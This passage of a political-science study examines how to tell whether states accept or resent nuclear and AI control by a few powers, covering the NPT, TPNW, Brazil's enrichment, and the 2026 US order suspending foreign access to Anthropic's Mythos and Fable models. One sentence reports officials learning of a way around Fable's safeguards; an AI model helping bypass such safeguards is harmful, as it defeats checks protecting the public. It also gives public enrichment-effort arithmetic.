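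Still, the repeated decisions on the virus are more informative than the single decision in 1995 to extend the NPT, after which the treaty no longer depended on its members agreeing to renew it. The two countries that hold the virus have had to come back and justify keeping it, and other members have been able to shorten the delay, as they did in 2011. Since the members insist on eventual destruction, most of them probably don't regard the two countries' custody as permanently justified. Their position looks like conditional acceptance in some cases and acquiescence in others, but the decisions alone can't show how common each is.

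### Votes on artificial intelligence

Most UN votes on military AI concern how states use the technology. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a Dutch and South Korean resolution on AI in the military domain by 159 votes to 2, with 5 abstentions. It affirms that international law applies to military AI and encourages states to discuss the risks. A government could vote for it whether it thought few or many countries should have such systems.

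The same is true of a 2025 text on AI in the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons. The text, as reproduced by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), calls for measures to keep these systems under human control and oversight until states have eliminated the weapons. The reference to elimination repeats the usual demand for disarmament, but the new request is about how nuclear-armed states run their arsenals. Governments have good reason to want a human in charge whether they accept those arsenals or condemn them.

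A Russian resolution in November 2026 was much more closely related to control. According to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), it opposes the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations, calls for wider access for developing countries and excludes military applications. The Assembly's economic committee approved it by 79 votes to 57, with 42 abstentions, and the full Assembly was due to consider it in December. Russia's deputy representative said that the resolution's supporters wanted to build their digital future without a handful of states and companies dictating to them.

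On its face, this is a vote against control by a few. Only 44 per cent of those voting supported it, but that does not mean the other 56 per cent accept such control. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) reports that 140 countries had supported a Chinese resolution in July 2024 that also called for wider access to AI for developing countries. At least 61 of them did not vote for the Russian text. Some may have disliked the passage on monopolies. Others may have been unwilling to support a Russian proposal during the war in Ukraine, especially one co-sponsored, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026), by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua.

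The published reasons for opposing it are also second-hand. The Russian diplomat said that Western states resisted the parts on sharing technology and development assistance and hid their real aims behind pretexts. He had an obvious interest in describing them as defenders of a monopoly. A separate vote on the monopoly passage, like the 2024 vote on China's export paragraph, would help show how many governments objected to the complaint itself. A vote on the same passage in a resolution from Brazil or Kenya would be better still.

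## Treaty membership, hedging and independent capability

A government can vote for a UN resolution against monopolies without spending money or changing any policy. It sacrifices more when it opens a factory to inspectors, and more still when it gives up a finished weapon. Acts that require a greater sacrifice are usually better evidence of acceptance, unless the government acted to please an ally or escape a threat.

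The table lists six acts, roughly from the least to the most burdensome for a state, though the order differs between countries. Jamaica gave up almost nothing by joining the TPNW, but the Netherlands would have to abandon NATO's nuclear policy to join.

| Act | What acceptance predicts | What else would produce the act |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the NPT | States join early, without reward or pressure | An ally's pressure, access to reactors, no wish for a bomb |
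| Accepting extra inspection | Even states with sensitive plants agree | A supplier's condition, or nothing to inspect |
| Declining a capability it could build | Restraint outlasts rewards and protection | A vanished threat, an ally's protection, the expense |
| Hedging | States seldom hedge | Demand for energy, exports or prestige |
| Backing a rival treaty | States that accept the five's exemption stay out | Regional solidarity, or no new obligations |
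| Leaving | States stay even when they could safely leave | A wish for a bomb, or a security crisis |

### Joining and complying

Few members of the NPT have tried to build a bomb, but they might have behaved the same way without the treaty, because states that never wanted a bomb had the least reason to stay out. This *selection problem* makes it hard to tell whether the treaty restrains its members.

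Suppose 150 states can join a treaty against nuclear weapons, and joining has no effect on what they do later. A hundred of them have little interest in a bomb, and 2 per cent of these start a weapons programme. The other 50 are tempted, and 40 per cent of them start one. Most of the uninterested states join, and most of the tempted ones stay out.

| | Members | Share starting a programme | Non-members | Share starting a programme |
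|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterested | 90 | 2% | 10 | 2% |
| Tempted | 10 | 40% | 40 | 40% |
| All | 100 | 6% | 50 | 32% |

Non-members start programmes about five times as often as members, even though the treaty has changed nobody's behaviour. If the treaty instead halved the rate among tempted members, to 20 per cent, the rate among all members would fall only from 6 to 4 per cent. A researcher who saw only the bottom row could hardly tell whether the treaty worked.

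To test whether the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restrains states, researchers must compare members that are tempted to seek nuclear weapons with non-members that are also tempted, but nobody can observe temptation directly. In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu (2016) used the treaties each state had joined to estimate how inclined it was to make such commitments. They adjusted for this inclination when comparing NPT members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, which suggests that the treaty restrains some of them.

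This correction is only as accurate as the estimate it uses. A government may readily sign treaties in general and still want nuclear weapons. Iraq and Libya both ran secret nuclear weapons programmes while they belonged to the NPT.

If Fuhrmann and Lupu are right, the treaty kept some members from seeking a bomb, but that doesn't show that those members accept the privilege of the five nuclear-weapon states. In the compliance model, membership could raise the penalty *p*, because inspectors make cheating easier to detect; the gain *g*, because neighbours also abstain; or *l*, the weight a state gives to the arrangement being rightful. Any of these would reduce the number of weapons programmes.

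In *Signing Away the Bomb* (2022), Jeffrey Kaplow also judges the non-proliferation regime a surprising success, and he connects members' restraint to their confidence that others are keeping their promises. A government can have that confidence without thinking that the five deserve their arsenals, so his explanation relies more on *g* than on *l*. Researchers could separate the two by looking at what happens after inspectors catch a member cheating. If restraint depends on reassurance, it should weaken among the cheat's neighbours, who have the most to fear. It should weaken less if it comes from conviction.

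In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons attributes much of the nuclear nonproliferation regime's wide membership to American effort. She argues that governments closely tied to the American-led order generally needed less persuading, while others joined only after greater diplomatic effort, inducements or threats. Her cases include Japan, Indonesia, Egypt and Cuba. Japan hesitated despite being a close ally, signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1970 but ratifying it only in 1976.

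Her argument makes early membership hard to interpret. A close partner of the United States may have joined quickly because it shared American views about nuclear weapons, or because it depended on American protection and wanted to avoid a quarrel. Late membership after heavy pressure is easier to interpret, since a government that needed years of threats and inducements probably did not join out of conviction.

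Ireland is a better candidate for a state that genuinely accepted restriction. It began campaigning at the UN in 1958 for an agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, a decade before the NPT opened for signature, and it joined the treaty it had helped to inspire without being pressed. But Ireland later joined the TPNW too, so its support for restriction did not mean that it accepted a permanent exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states.

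### Accepting more inspection

NPT members can choose to accept more than the basic inspections by adopting the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA drew up after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme in 1991. The protocol gives inspectors more information and lets them visit more places at short notice. More than 140 states have brought it into force.

Most of these states have few or no nuclear facilities, so the protocol requires only some paperwork and an occasional visit from inspectors. A state with a centrifuge plant takes a greater risk, because inspectors could learn how its machines work. Its agreement is therefore better evidence that it supports the regime, unless it agreed because it needed something in return.

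States often accept the Additional Protocol to gain access to nuclear equipment, since some suppliers sell only to countries that have it. To separate this motive from acceptance of the controls themselves, a researcher could look for states that accepted the protocol before they wanted to buy anything, or that kept it after their supplier stopped requiring it. Refusal is ambiguous as well, because a government that refuses may be hiding a weapons programme, guarding a commercial design or protesting that the five recognised nuclear-weapon states don't face the same obligation.

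### Giving up a capability

If a state has built nuclear weapons and then destroyed them, inability to build them does not explain its compliance. South Africa built six bombs under apartheid, dismantled them and joined the NPT in 1991. In Africanews' *South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament* (2026), the country's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, says it is the only country to have developed nuclear weapons and then voluntarily destroyed them, and that humanitarian concerns have guided its disarmament efforts since then.

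A different government destroyed the bombs, and it gave different reasons. When President F. W. de Klerk revealed the programme in 1993, he said the weapons had become superfluous and an obstacle to South Africa's foreign relations. South Africa had agreed to a ceasefire in Angola, Cuban troops were leaving that country and the Cold War was ending. In the compliance model, the value of the bomb, *v*, had fallen sharply, so South Africa might have given it up whatever its leaders thought of the NPT. Some observers also suspect that the white government did not want a black-majority government to inherit the weapons.

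Lamola's explanation fits later South African policy better. A South African diplomat presided over the first review conference of the TPNW, and South Africa has also kept its highly enriched uranium despite American requests to give it up. A government could do both if it opposed nuclear weapons but also opposed letting only some states hold sensitive material. South Africa's disarmament is therefore weak evidence that it accepts control by five other states, even though it gave up about as much for non-proliferation as any state has.

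The same problem affects states that could build a bomb and never have. Japan and Germany have the technical skill, but American protection makes a bomb of their own less valuable to them. Continued restraint after an ally withdrew its protection would be much better evidence of acceptance, but withdrawing protection to test this would be extremely dangerous.

### Keeping the option open

Hedging means staying inside the rules while keeping or building the means to acquire the capability later. Ariel Levite's *Never Say Never Again* (2002) defined nuclear hedging as a strategy of keeping, or seeming to keep, the option of building weapons fairly quickly from domestic technology, within several weeks to a few years. This definition depends on a state's intent, which researchers can't observe, so they usually measure *latency*, the technical ability to build weapons.

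The material for a nuclear bomb comes mainly from two kinds of plant. Enrichment plants raise the share of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction, and reprocessing plants extract plutonium from spent reactor fuel. In *Almost Nuclear*, Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach (2015) recorded both kinds of plant worldwide from 1939 to 2012 and found them in more than 30 countries.

Their dataset has an entry for each plant. Coders record the technology, the years of construction and operation, and whether it was a laboratory, pilot plant or commercial plant. They also record whether the plant had a military purpose, whether the government kept it secret, whether foreigners helped to build it and whether inspectors had access. Researchers can count a country as latent from the year its first plant began operating, or use a stricter standard that excludes laboratories.

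Coders can establish most of these facts but cannot tell from them what a civilian plant is for. Enriching natural uranium for reactor fuel takes about three-quarters of the work needed to enrich it for a weapon. If a plant enriches uranium until the useful isotope makes up 4 per cent of it, and discards waste at 0.3 per cent, each kilogram of reactor fuel takes about 5.3 units of separative work, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A kilogram of uranium at 90 per cent, for a weapon, takes about 193 units, of which about 143 go into reaching 4 per cent.

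An enrichment plant built to fuel one large power reactor could instead make enough material for about 18 bombs a year. The reactor needs roughly 100,000 units of separative work a year. The IAEA assumes that a first bomb could need 25 kilograms of uranium-235, which takes about 5,400 units to produce at 90 per cent enrichment. The operator could use the same centrifuges, but would have to reconnect them and either evade inspectors or expel them.

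Researchers sometimes look for enrichment plants that make no commercial sense as a sign of hedging. A country with one reactor could buy fuel much more cheaply than it could enrich its own, so building a plant suggests another motive. But that motive might be fear of a fuel embargo, hope of exports or national pride. Secrecy and military management are stronger signs of hedging, though a navy may want enriched uranium for submarine reactors.

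A civilian nuclear plant can be evidence about whether a government accepts others' control of the technology, even if that government never considers a bomb. If it builds the plant because it doesn't trust foreign suppliers, it is rejecting dependence on them. Motive matters for national AI programmes too, because a country may want its own models for profit or to avoid relying on someone else's.

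### Brazil

Brazil has long criticised nuclear inequality, and it has a working enrichment plant but no nuclear weapons. It refused to sign the NPT in 1968 and called the treaty discriminatory for thirty years. From the late 1970s, its armed forces ran a nuclear programme outside international inspection, and in 1987 the president announced that the country could enrich uranium.

The programme then became more open. Brazil's 1988 constitution restricted nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. In 1991, Brazil and Argentina created a joint agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants, and both agreed to IAEA inspection. Brazil joined the NPT in 1998.

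Brazil kept its enrichment program. The main civilian plant, at Resende, supplies part of the fuel for the country's reactors and uses centrifuges that the navy developed. In 2004, Brazil put up panels that partly hid the centrifuges from IAEA inspectors, saying it was protecting industrial secrets. The two sides compromised later that year. The navy also wants enriched uranium for a nuclear-powered submarine, which the NPT permits.

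Any measure of nuclear latency would have to count Brazil as able to enrich uranium, but its intentions are less clear. The programme's military origins and the hidden centrifuges are consistent with hedging. Inspection by Argentina, a former rival, is less consistent with it, because Argentina would have had a strong interest in reporting a bomb. Brazil may value enrichment mainly for its industry, its submarine and its standing as a major power.

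Brazil has also declined to sign the Additional Protocol. In its 2008 national defence strategy, it said it would accept no further restrictions under the NPT until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress towards disarming. This is conditional acceptance, and it fits the Brazilian complaint, reported by Tannenwald, that new obligations would widen the imbalance between the nuclear states and the rest. But the condition would also suit a country that wanted to protect its centrifuge designs, because the five nuclear-weapon states were unlikely to meet it soon.

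The inspections with Argentina offer a partial test of whether fairness mattered to Brazil. Brazil accepted inspections that Argentina also accepted, but refused the Additional Protocol, which the five nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept on the same terms. This is what one would expect if fairness mattered, but it isn't conclusive, because each country also had a practical reason to watch its neighbour, and the protocol would give inspectors wider access than the joint agency has. The Nuclear Suppliers Group made refusal easier in 2011, when it agreed to accept the arrangement with Argentina as an alternative to the protocol for sales of enrichment technology.

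Brazil reacted similarly to proposals for multilateral fuel supply. In 2009, the IAEA's governing board approved, by 23 votes to 8, a reserve of reactor fuel that Russia would hold for countries whose suppliers had cut them off. Brazil voted against it. A year later, the board approved, by 28 votes to none, a fuel bank that the IAEA itself would own, and Brazil was one of six countries that abstained. Critics in the developing world feared that guaranteed fuel would become an argument against letting more countries enrich uranium.

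Brazil's move from opposition to abstention may mean that it objected less to an international owner than to a nuclear-weapon state as owner. That would be useful evidence of its views on who should control a technology, separate from whether anyone should. But supporters of the fuel bank had another year to reassure doubters, and Brazil could see after the first vote that opposition would fail. Either could also explain the change.

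In the 2006 poll, 60 per cent of urban Brazilians supported stopping *new* producers of nuclear fuel. This does not necessarily conflict with the government's position, because respondents could count Brazil among the existing producers. Brazil had opened the Resende plant in May 2006, just as interviewing began.

The government could hold the same view without contradiction. A state that already enriches gains some status, and perhaps some business, if no other state starts. It may still resist a fuel bank or stricter inspections if it suspects the restrictions will eventually reach its own plants. Few respondents are likely to have known much about Resende, so some may have supported the ban for other reasons, such as fear of an Iranian bomb. Either way, the poll is poor evidence that Brazilians would accept being excluded themselves.

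### Joining a rival treaty

States that reject the exemption for the five nuclear-weapon states can also join the TPNW. It has 75 parties and another 26 signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026), which quotes the General Assembly's president calling this a majority of the world's countries. Four of the 101 (the Holy See, Palestine, the Cook Islands and Niue) are not full UN members, so the treaty has attracted a thin majority of the UN's members, 97 of 193.

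Membership is uneven across regions. Of the 73 parties that had joined by the end of 2024, 26 were in Latin America and the Caribbean, 17 in Africa, 14 in Asia and 11 in the Pacific. Only five were in Europe: Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See. Two more parties have joined since, too few to change this pattern much.

Javadi, in *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, used a broader measure of support, counting states that had joined, signed or merely voted for the text in 2017. By that standard, every African state supported the treaty in December 2023, while 36 of 47 European states opposed it. Yet fewer than a third of African states had become parties a year later. Worldwide, at least 47 of the 122 states that voted for the treaty still haven't joined.

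Some of those 47 may have had second thoughts, or may have voted for the treaty because doing so had no downside for them. Others may be slow because a small foreign ministry has many treaties to get through parliament. Ratifying late is therefore weak evidence that a state accepts the five's position.

Joining the treaty also adds few obligations for many of its parties, because they belong to regional treaties that already ban nuclear weapons from Latin America, Africa and the South Pacific. The main drawback is annoying the nuclear-weapon states. In October 2020, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified the treaty and urged them to withdraw. Within days, Honduras nevertheless became the fiftieth state to ratify, which was enough to bring the treaty into force.

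NATO members would have much more to lose by joining, and none has. The selection problem therefore applies to the TPNW too. Most of the states that joined had little to lose, so the membership list reflects how much governments risked by joining as well as how many object to the privilege of the five recognized nuclear-weapon states. Portugal's or Norway's government might object just as strongly as Namibia's and still stay out.

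The treaty held its first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Its president, Xolisa Mabhongo, told reporters on the fourth day that he would seek new members, including states that rely on another country's nuclear protection. According to Bích Hồng's *Chủ tịch Hội nghị TPNW cảnh báo rủi ro*, the conference was due to adopt a political declaration on its last day. The declaration was to reaffirm concern about the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons and to cover help for victims of nuclear tests, the role of scientists and risks from AI.

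VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference* reports that delegates described the TPNW as complementing the NPT. *The 2026 Review Conference* (Hanson, 2026) similarly traces the TPNW to non-nuclear states, many of which had concluded by 2015 that the NPT would not bring disarmament but did not intend to abandon it. This fits the view that most non-nuclear states accept restriction but reject the nuclear powers' exemption from it. Delegates may also have found it safer to call the treaties complementary than to announce a challenge to the NPT.

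### Protest that stabilises the order

For half a century, states have been creating new forums where they can object to nuclear inequality. In *The Road to Prohibition*, Egeland (2017) asks why states kept creating disarmament forums when no negotiation in them had directly led to the dismantling of any warhead. He identifies three waves of expansion, in 1975–78, 1991–99 and 2013–17, and connects each to a crisis in the legitimacy of the nuclear order.

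In Egeland's account, non-nuclear states resent their permanent legal subordination and want recognition as equals. When disarmament stalls and a review conference disappoints them, they press for new institutions. The first wave of pressure led to a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament in 1978, and the second included a request to the International Court of Justice for an opinion on nuclear weapons. These forums let governments resist symbolically and gave them some sense of progress. The pressure then eased, although the five nuclear-weapon states kept their weapons.

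Egeland argues that protest helped to stabilise the inequality it was aimed at. A new forum is evidence of discontent, but if he is right, the quiet years afterwards are not evidence that governments have come to accept the five's position. They may only have found somewhere to express their objections.

One objection is that the waves of protest have become more radical, which is hard to explain if each forum satisfied the protesters. The 1978 special session brought nuclear and non-nuclear governments together to discuss disarmament, whereas the 2017 treaty made nuclear weapons illegal for its members. Perhaps each disappointment taught non-nuclear governments to ask for more. Egeland could reply that the forums only had to postpone a break with the NPT, which survived all three waves almost intact.

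Egeland himself doubts that the TPNW fits the old cycle of protest and renewed legitimacy. He thinks the treaty may end that cycle because it rejects in law the NPT's distinction between nuclear and non-nuclear states, which shaped the system that earlier forums worked within. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies also boycotted the negotiations, which makes it harder for them to claim that the treaty shows they are listening.

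The evidence since then is mixed. TPNW members still attend NPT meetings and call the two treaties complementary, as one would expect if the ban had become another outlet. But they have also built a separate institution, with its own conferences and membership, in which the five nuclear-weapon states have no special status. It would be clearer that the cycle had ended if a group of TPNW members left the NPT together, or refused to renew cooperation under it until the five disarmed.

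### The review conference as a ritual

Some scholars find a similar stabilising effect in the NPT's review conferences, which they compare to rituals. Diplomats meet at regular intervals, repeat familiar formulas and reaffirm shared values, although it is unclear how this prevents nuclear war. Through this repetition, participants come to see deterrence and very gradual disarmament as the only realistic policies, and they are reassured that someone has the danger under control.

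On this view, the promise of disarmament in Article VI matters even if nobody expects the five recognized nuclear states to keep it soon. It lets non-nuclear states take part without admitting that their lower status is permanent. The ritual can also create an opening for dissent, because it keeps reminding people of a world without nuclear weapons. The 2010 NPT review conference expressed concern about the humanitarian consequences of nuclear war, and governments that wanted a ban later used this language outside the NPT to challenge deterrence.

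Comparing the conferences to a ritual helps explain why governments keep attending ones that fail. The comparison is harder to test, because a successful conference would strengthen the ritual, a failed one could still reassure those present, and a revolt could count as the ritual's disruptive side. Diplomats also have ordinary reasons to attend: to protect their country's access to reactors, meet their counterparts and stop others from agreeing on something harmful in their absence.

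The 2026 review conference, held in New York in April and May, followed the familiar pattern until its last day. According to the Arms Control Association, members expressed general support for the treaty throughout. But on the first day the United States led a long objection to Iran becoming one of 35 vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial role. Iran wanted the conference to condemn American and Israeli attacks on nuclear sites that had been under IAEA inspection.

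One paragraph of the eight-page final draft stated that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". Diplomats told the association that the United States insisted on keeping language faulting Iran. Iran rejected that language and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier condemnation of the attacks. On 22 May, the conference's president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, decided that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.

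Viet stressed that no single state had blocked the document. He said that more than one section had caused difficulties and that he had wanted to protect his neutrality. Because of his decision, no government had to support or oppose the text on the record. For a researcher, the outcome is even less informative than the 1995 consensus, when governments at least knew what they were letting pass.

Only 130 of the 191 members took part. The absence of nearly a third might be a sign of quiet withdrawal, but many small states can't spare diplomats for four weeks in New York. If members stayed away because they had lost faith in the treaty, they would probably have attended earlier conferences and kept going to other long UN meetings in 2026.

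### Leaving

Withdrawal seems like the clearest way to reject an arrangement. Beetham counts expressed consent as part of legitimacy, so a departure both reveals and causes a loss of legitimacy. Pretorius and Sauer argue that non-nuclear states could legitimately leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty to press the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to disarm.

Pretorius and Sauer cite a count of 200 withdrawals from international organisations since 1945, but only North Korea has announced its departure from the NPT. This might be because members value the treaty unusually highly. It might also be because leaving is unusually dangerous, since other governments would suspect any state that left of wanting a bomb.

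A state that wants to leave the treaty must give the Security Council three months' notice and explain which "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. The Council's permanent members are the five nuclear-weapon states. A government that left because it found the treaty unjust would have to present its objection as a threat to its supreme interests, so researchers could not take its stated reason at face value.

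North Korea gave notice in 1993 that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, suspended its withdrawal, and announced in 2003 that it was leaving. It tested its first bomb in 2006. Its exit is good evidence that it wanted nuclear weapons, but it hardly shows whether the government thought the treaty was fair, since a state that badly wants a bomb would leave even a treaty it considered fair.

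Iran was still a member at the 2026 conference, after two nuclear-armed states had bombed its facilities. Staying under those conditions is weak evidence of acceptance. Iran may have feared that leaving would bring more attacks, or it may have wanted to keep the legal right to nuclear energy that the treaty affirms and a forum for its complaints.

Pretorius and Sauer point out that when the consequences of leaving are too severe, discontented members may stay in the treaty but stop contributing, resist passively or lose interest. These partial withdrawals are probably more common than formal ones, but they are hard to distinguish from laziness, lack of money or a busy schedule. A collective departure would be easier to interpret. If twenty states with no prospect of building a bomb gave notice on the same day and cited Article VI, a desire for weapons would be an implausible explanation.

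### What a country score rewards

Analysts sometimes combine these indicators into a score for each country. The Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2026* evaluates countries on disarmament, non-proliferation and nuclear security. The series began in 2012 to monitor whether governments were carrying out what the 2010 NPT conference had agreed.

The first heading in the non-proliferation chapter is on "acceptance and compliance", but acceptance here means taking on obligations. That heading covers membership of the NPT, respect for its main rules and nuclear-weapon-free zones. Others cover inspection agreements, cooperation with the IAEA, export controls and openness about civilian programmes. These are sensible tests of how well a state performs its duties.

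Scores based on treaty membership and compliance can wrongly rank states by how justified they think the NPT's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states is. Suppose a simplified score gives one point each for joining the NPT, obeying it, accepting basic inspections, accepting the Additional Protocol and controlling exports. One state has no nuclear industry and resents the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the treaty, but does all these things because it depends on an ally's aid. It scores 5. Another state thinks the position of those five is justified but refuses the Additional Protocol to protect its centrifuge designs, so it scores 4.

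Pressure could raise two states' scores at once. Under its export controls heading, the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace considers whether suppliers require the Additional Protocol before they sell nuclear goods. A supplier that imposes this condition would score well there, and a buyer that gives in would score well on inspections. Both scores would describe conduct accurately, but the buyer's would be little evidence of what it thought of the condition.

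The disarmament chapter covers different conduct, including UN votes and the TPNW. A country that joins the TPNW is rejecting the exemption that the NPT gives the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. Scoring disarmament separately from non-proliferation avoids mixing signs of that rejection with signs of compliance. Researchers using such scores to study acceptance could also record what each state received for an act, who had pressed for it and whether the state kept to it after the reward or pressure ended.

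## The 2026 dispute over access to restricted AI models

In 2026, control of the most capable AI models became a dispute between governments within a few weeks. Many had to say what they wanted before they had settled on a policy, whereas governments have had decades to get used to the NPT.

### Two controllers

Anthropic, an American AI developer, imposed the first restriction in spring 2026, when it gave its model Claude Mythos Preview only to organisations it had selected. The model was good at finding flaws in software, which helps attackers as well as defenders. In June Anthropic launched a successor in two versions, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was open to the public, while Mythos 5 lacked some of Fable 5's safeguards and went to fewer customers.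 According to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème*, about 150 organisations in sectors such as energy, water and health had Mythos 5, across more than fifteen countries including France, Germany, Japan, India and South Korea.

On 12 June the American government imposed its own restriction, ordering Anthropic by letter to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The order was the first known American export control on a particular AI model. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, including Americans, to be sure of complying.

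Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. The company believed that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, and said the technique had exposed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It called the order a misunderstanding, but also said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a transparent, fair statutory process based on technical facts.

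Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it, while accepting that the government should have some such power. A researcher would need to record both the shutdown and the complaint, because the shutdown alone would suggest acceptance and the complaint alone would suggest defiance. The company's endorsement of the power is also weak evidence of acceptance, since the process it described did not yet exist.

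The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let some American organisations that defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again, around 100 of them according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). On 30 June it lifted the controls, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks proactively. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had worked with the company to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. The Free Press Journal reports that a set of American organisations had access to Mythos 5 again when Fable came back. A French water company that had used Mythos 5 in early June apparently still had less access to it than an American one.

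In July, Business Standard, citing Reuters, reported that China might do something similar. Chinese authorities had spent a month asking Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to limit foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The talks were about unreleased models, and the authorities had not made a decision or set a timetable.

### What governments asked for

The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, met in Evian, France, three days after the American order. President Emmanuel Macron called it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of the most advanced models but described their reaction as "strictly nationalist", according to the Associated Press report *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). He warned that American AI firms would lose value if their government could switch off access.

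In *G7*, the transcript of his closing press conference, Macron (2026) said that better regulation should keep these models away from authoritarian regimes and that democracies should set common standards. So he accepted restriction and did not dispute that American companies should hold the models. He objected to being excluded and wanted some say in the rules. Binder and Heupel's scheme would record his remarks as a critical statement and omit most of these distinctions.

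The Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, was a guest at the summit. Clubic reports that he shared Macron's worry about a sudden cut-off and thought democracies must have unrestricted access. The official English text, Embassy of India, Kathmandu's *English Translation of Prime Minister's statement during the G7 Summit* (2026), is milder. In it, Modi says that access should be "broad and inclusive" and that democratic nations should have the models to protect their critical information infrastructure, but he doesn't mention a cut-off or the United States. He may have said more in the room. A coder working from the press would place India closer to rejection than one working from the official text.

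Modi argued that no country is secure in cyberspace unless all countries are, which is a case for giving defensive tools to everyone, but he asked for access for democracies. He wanted the benefits of AI to reach the whole Global South but did not ask for every country there to have the restricted models. He also recommended common standards, like those in civil aviation and shipping, which suggests that India wanted to help write the rules.

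Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, asked for less, saying it was in the "mutual interest" of both sides that Europeans could safely use the best models (The National, 2026). She also praised American efforts to make AI companies act responsibly. She had good reason to praise the United States while asking it for a favour, so her remarks are weak evidence of what she thought of American control.

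OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also spoke, telling the leaders not to cede their responsibilities to laboratories like his. Like the permanent members' praise of the Security Council, his statement is a controller's comment on its own position. The heads of Mistral and Cohere, smaller AI companies in France and Canada, warned about depending on American suppliers, but their companies compete with those suppliers.

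The leaders' joint text is even less informative. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) asks finance ministers to discuss the risks of AI and asks cybersecurity experts to share information, but it doesn't mention access to models. Its call on all countries "to avoid arbitrary export restrictions" appears in a paragraph about energy and other commodities, though an automated search for the phrase could easily count it as criticism of the American order. All seven leaders, including Donald Trump, had to agree to the statement, so the others could have felt strongly about access even though the text omits it. Egypt, Kenya and South Korea also backed the statement, but most of it is about trade and growth, so their support is almost no evidence of their views on AI.

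### The trusted partners

The main proposal at the summit was to let "trusted partners" use the restricted American models. These partners could be countries or companies, and would use the models to strengthen their cyber defences against rivals such as China, according to *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, a Reuters report in Japan Today. Several delegations raised the idea with Lutnick around the opening dinner. Clubic reports that the summit ended without an agreement and that Washington rejected a request for a bilateral exemption.

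A trusted partner would get preferential access, but the United States would still decide who qualified, and presumably who stopped qualifying. If companies could qualify on their own, a French bank might get the model without the French government having any influence over the terms. A government's request for this status shows that it objects to its own exclusion, but not whether it thinks the United States is entitled to exclude anyone.

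Other governments might also join simply because everyone else was joining. According to an *Economist* editorial republished by Hindustan Times, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks the rest of the world will sign up to America's system if America regulates the release of new models by itself. Voeten's account of the Security Council would predict much the same even if nobody believed that America had the right to set the rules. A government would gain from using the standard that its banks, suppliers and allies already used.

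### Offers and objections from outside the G7

On the last day of the summit, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said that Beijing was speeding up the creation of a global AI cooperation organisation and invited every country to join. Stan (2026), in *China pitches free AI for the developing world*, contrasts this invitation and China's cheap or free models with the G7's talk of trusted partners.

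China and the United States lead in AI, so China's offer is a bid for support by one of the controllers. A developing country might join because it objects to American control, or just because it wants free models. It might also apply to be an American trusted partner. Membership would be better evidence of a country's views if the organisation gave its members real power over Chinese models and they used it. If the consultations reported in July led China to limit foreign access to its next models, members that protested would be objecting to control by a few, or at least to their own exclusion. Members that had criticised the United States in June but said nothing about China's limits would look more like China's allies than opponents of monopoly.

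In November a UN committee approved a resolution that criticised AI monopolies more directly than anything the leaders said at Evian. The 79 votes in favour are hard to interpret, however, because Russia sponsored the resolution.

### Britain loses its early access and gets it back

Britain is an especially useful case because it had privileged access, lost it and regained it within a few weeks. Its AI Security Institute tests new models before their release but can't block a release. The institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before the model's launch in June. The order of 12 June covered all foreign nationals, so on its face it barred the institute's British staff from the model.

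In September Britain and the United States announced a partnership on military AI and autonomous systems (Business Quarter, *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure*, 2026). Late that month the White House asked American developers to stop giving the institute their unreleased models. The administration's reason was that the companies are American and the United States should test their systems first (Kommersant, *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки*, 2026). The companies did not object, and Anthropic limited the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1.

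Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied against the request. By 11 October the administration had withdrawn it, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relies on a report in the *Telegraph*.

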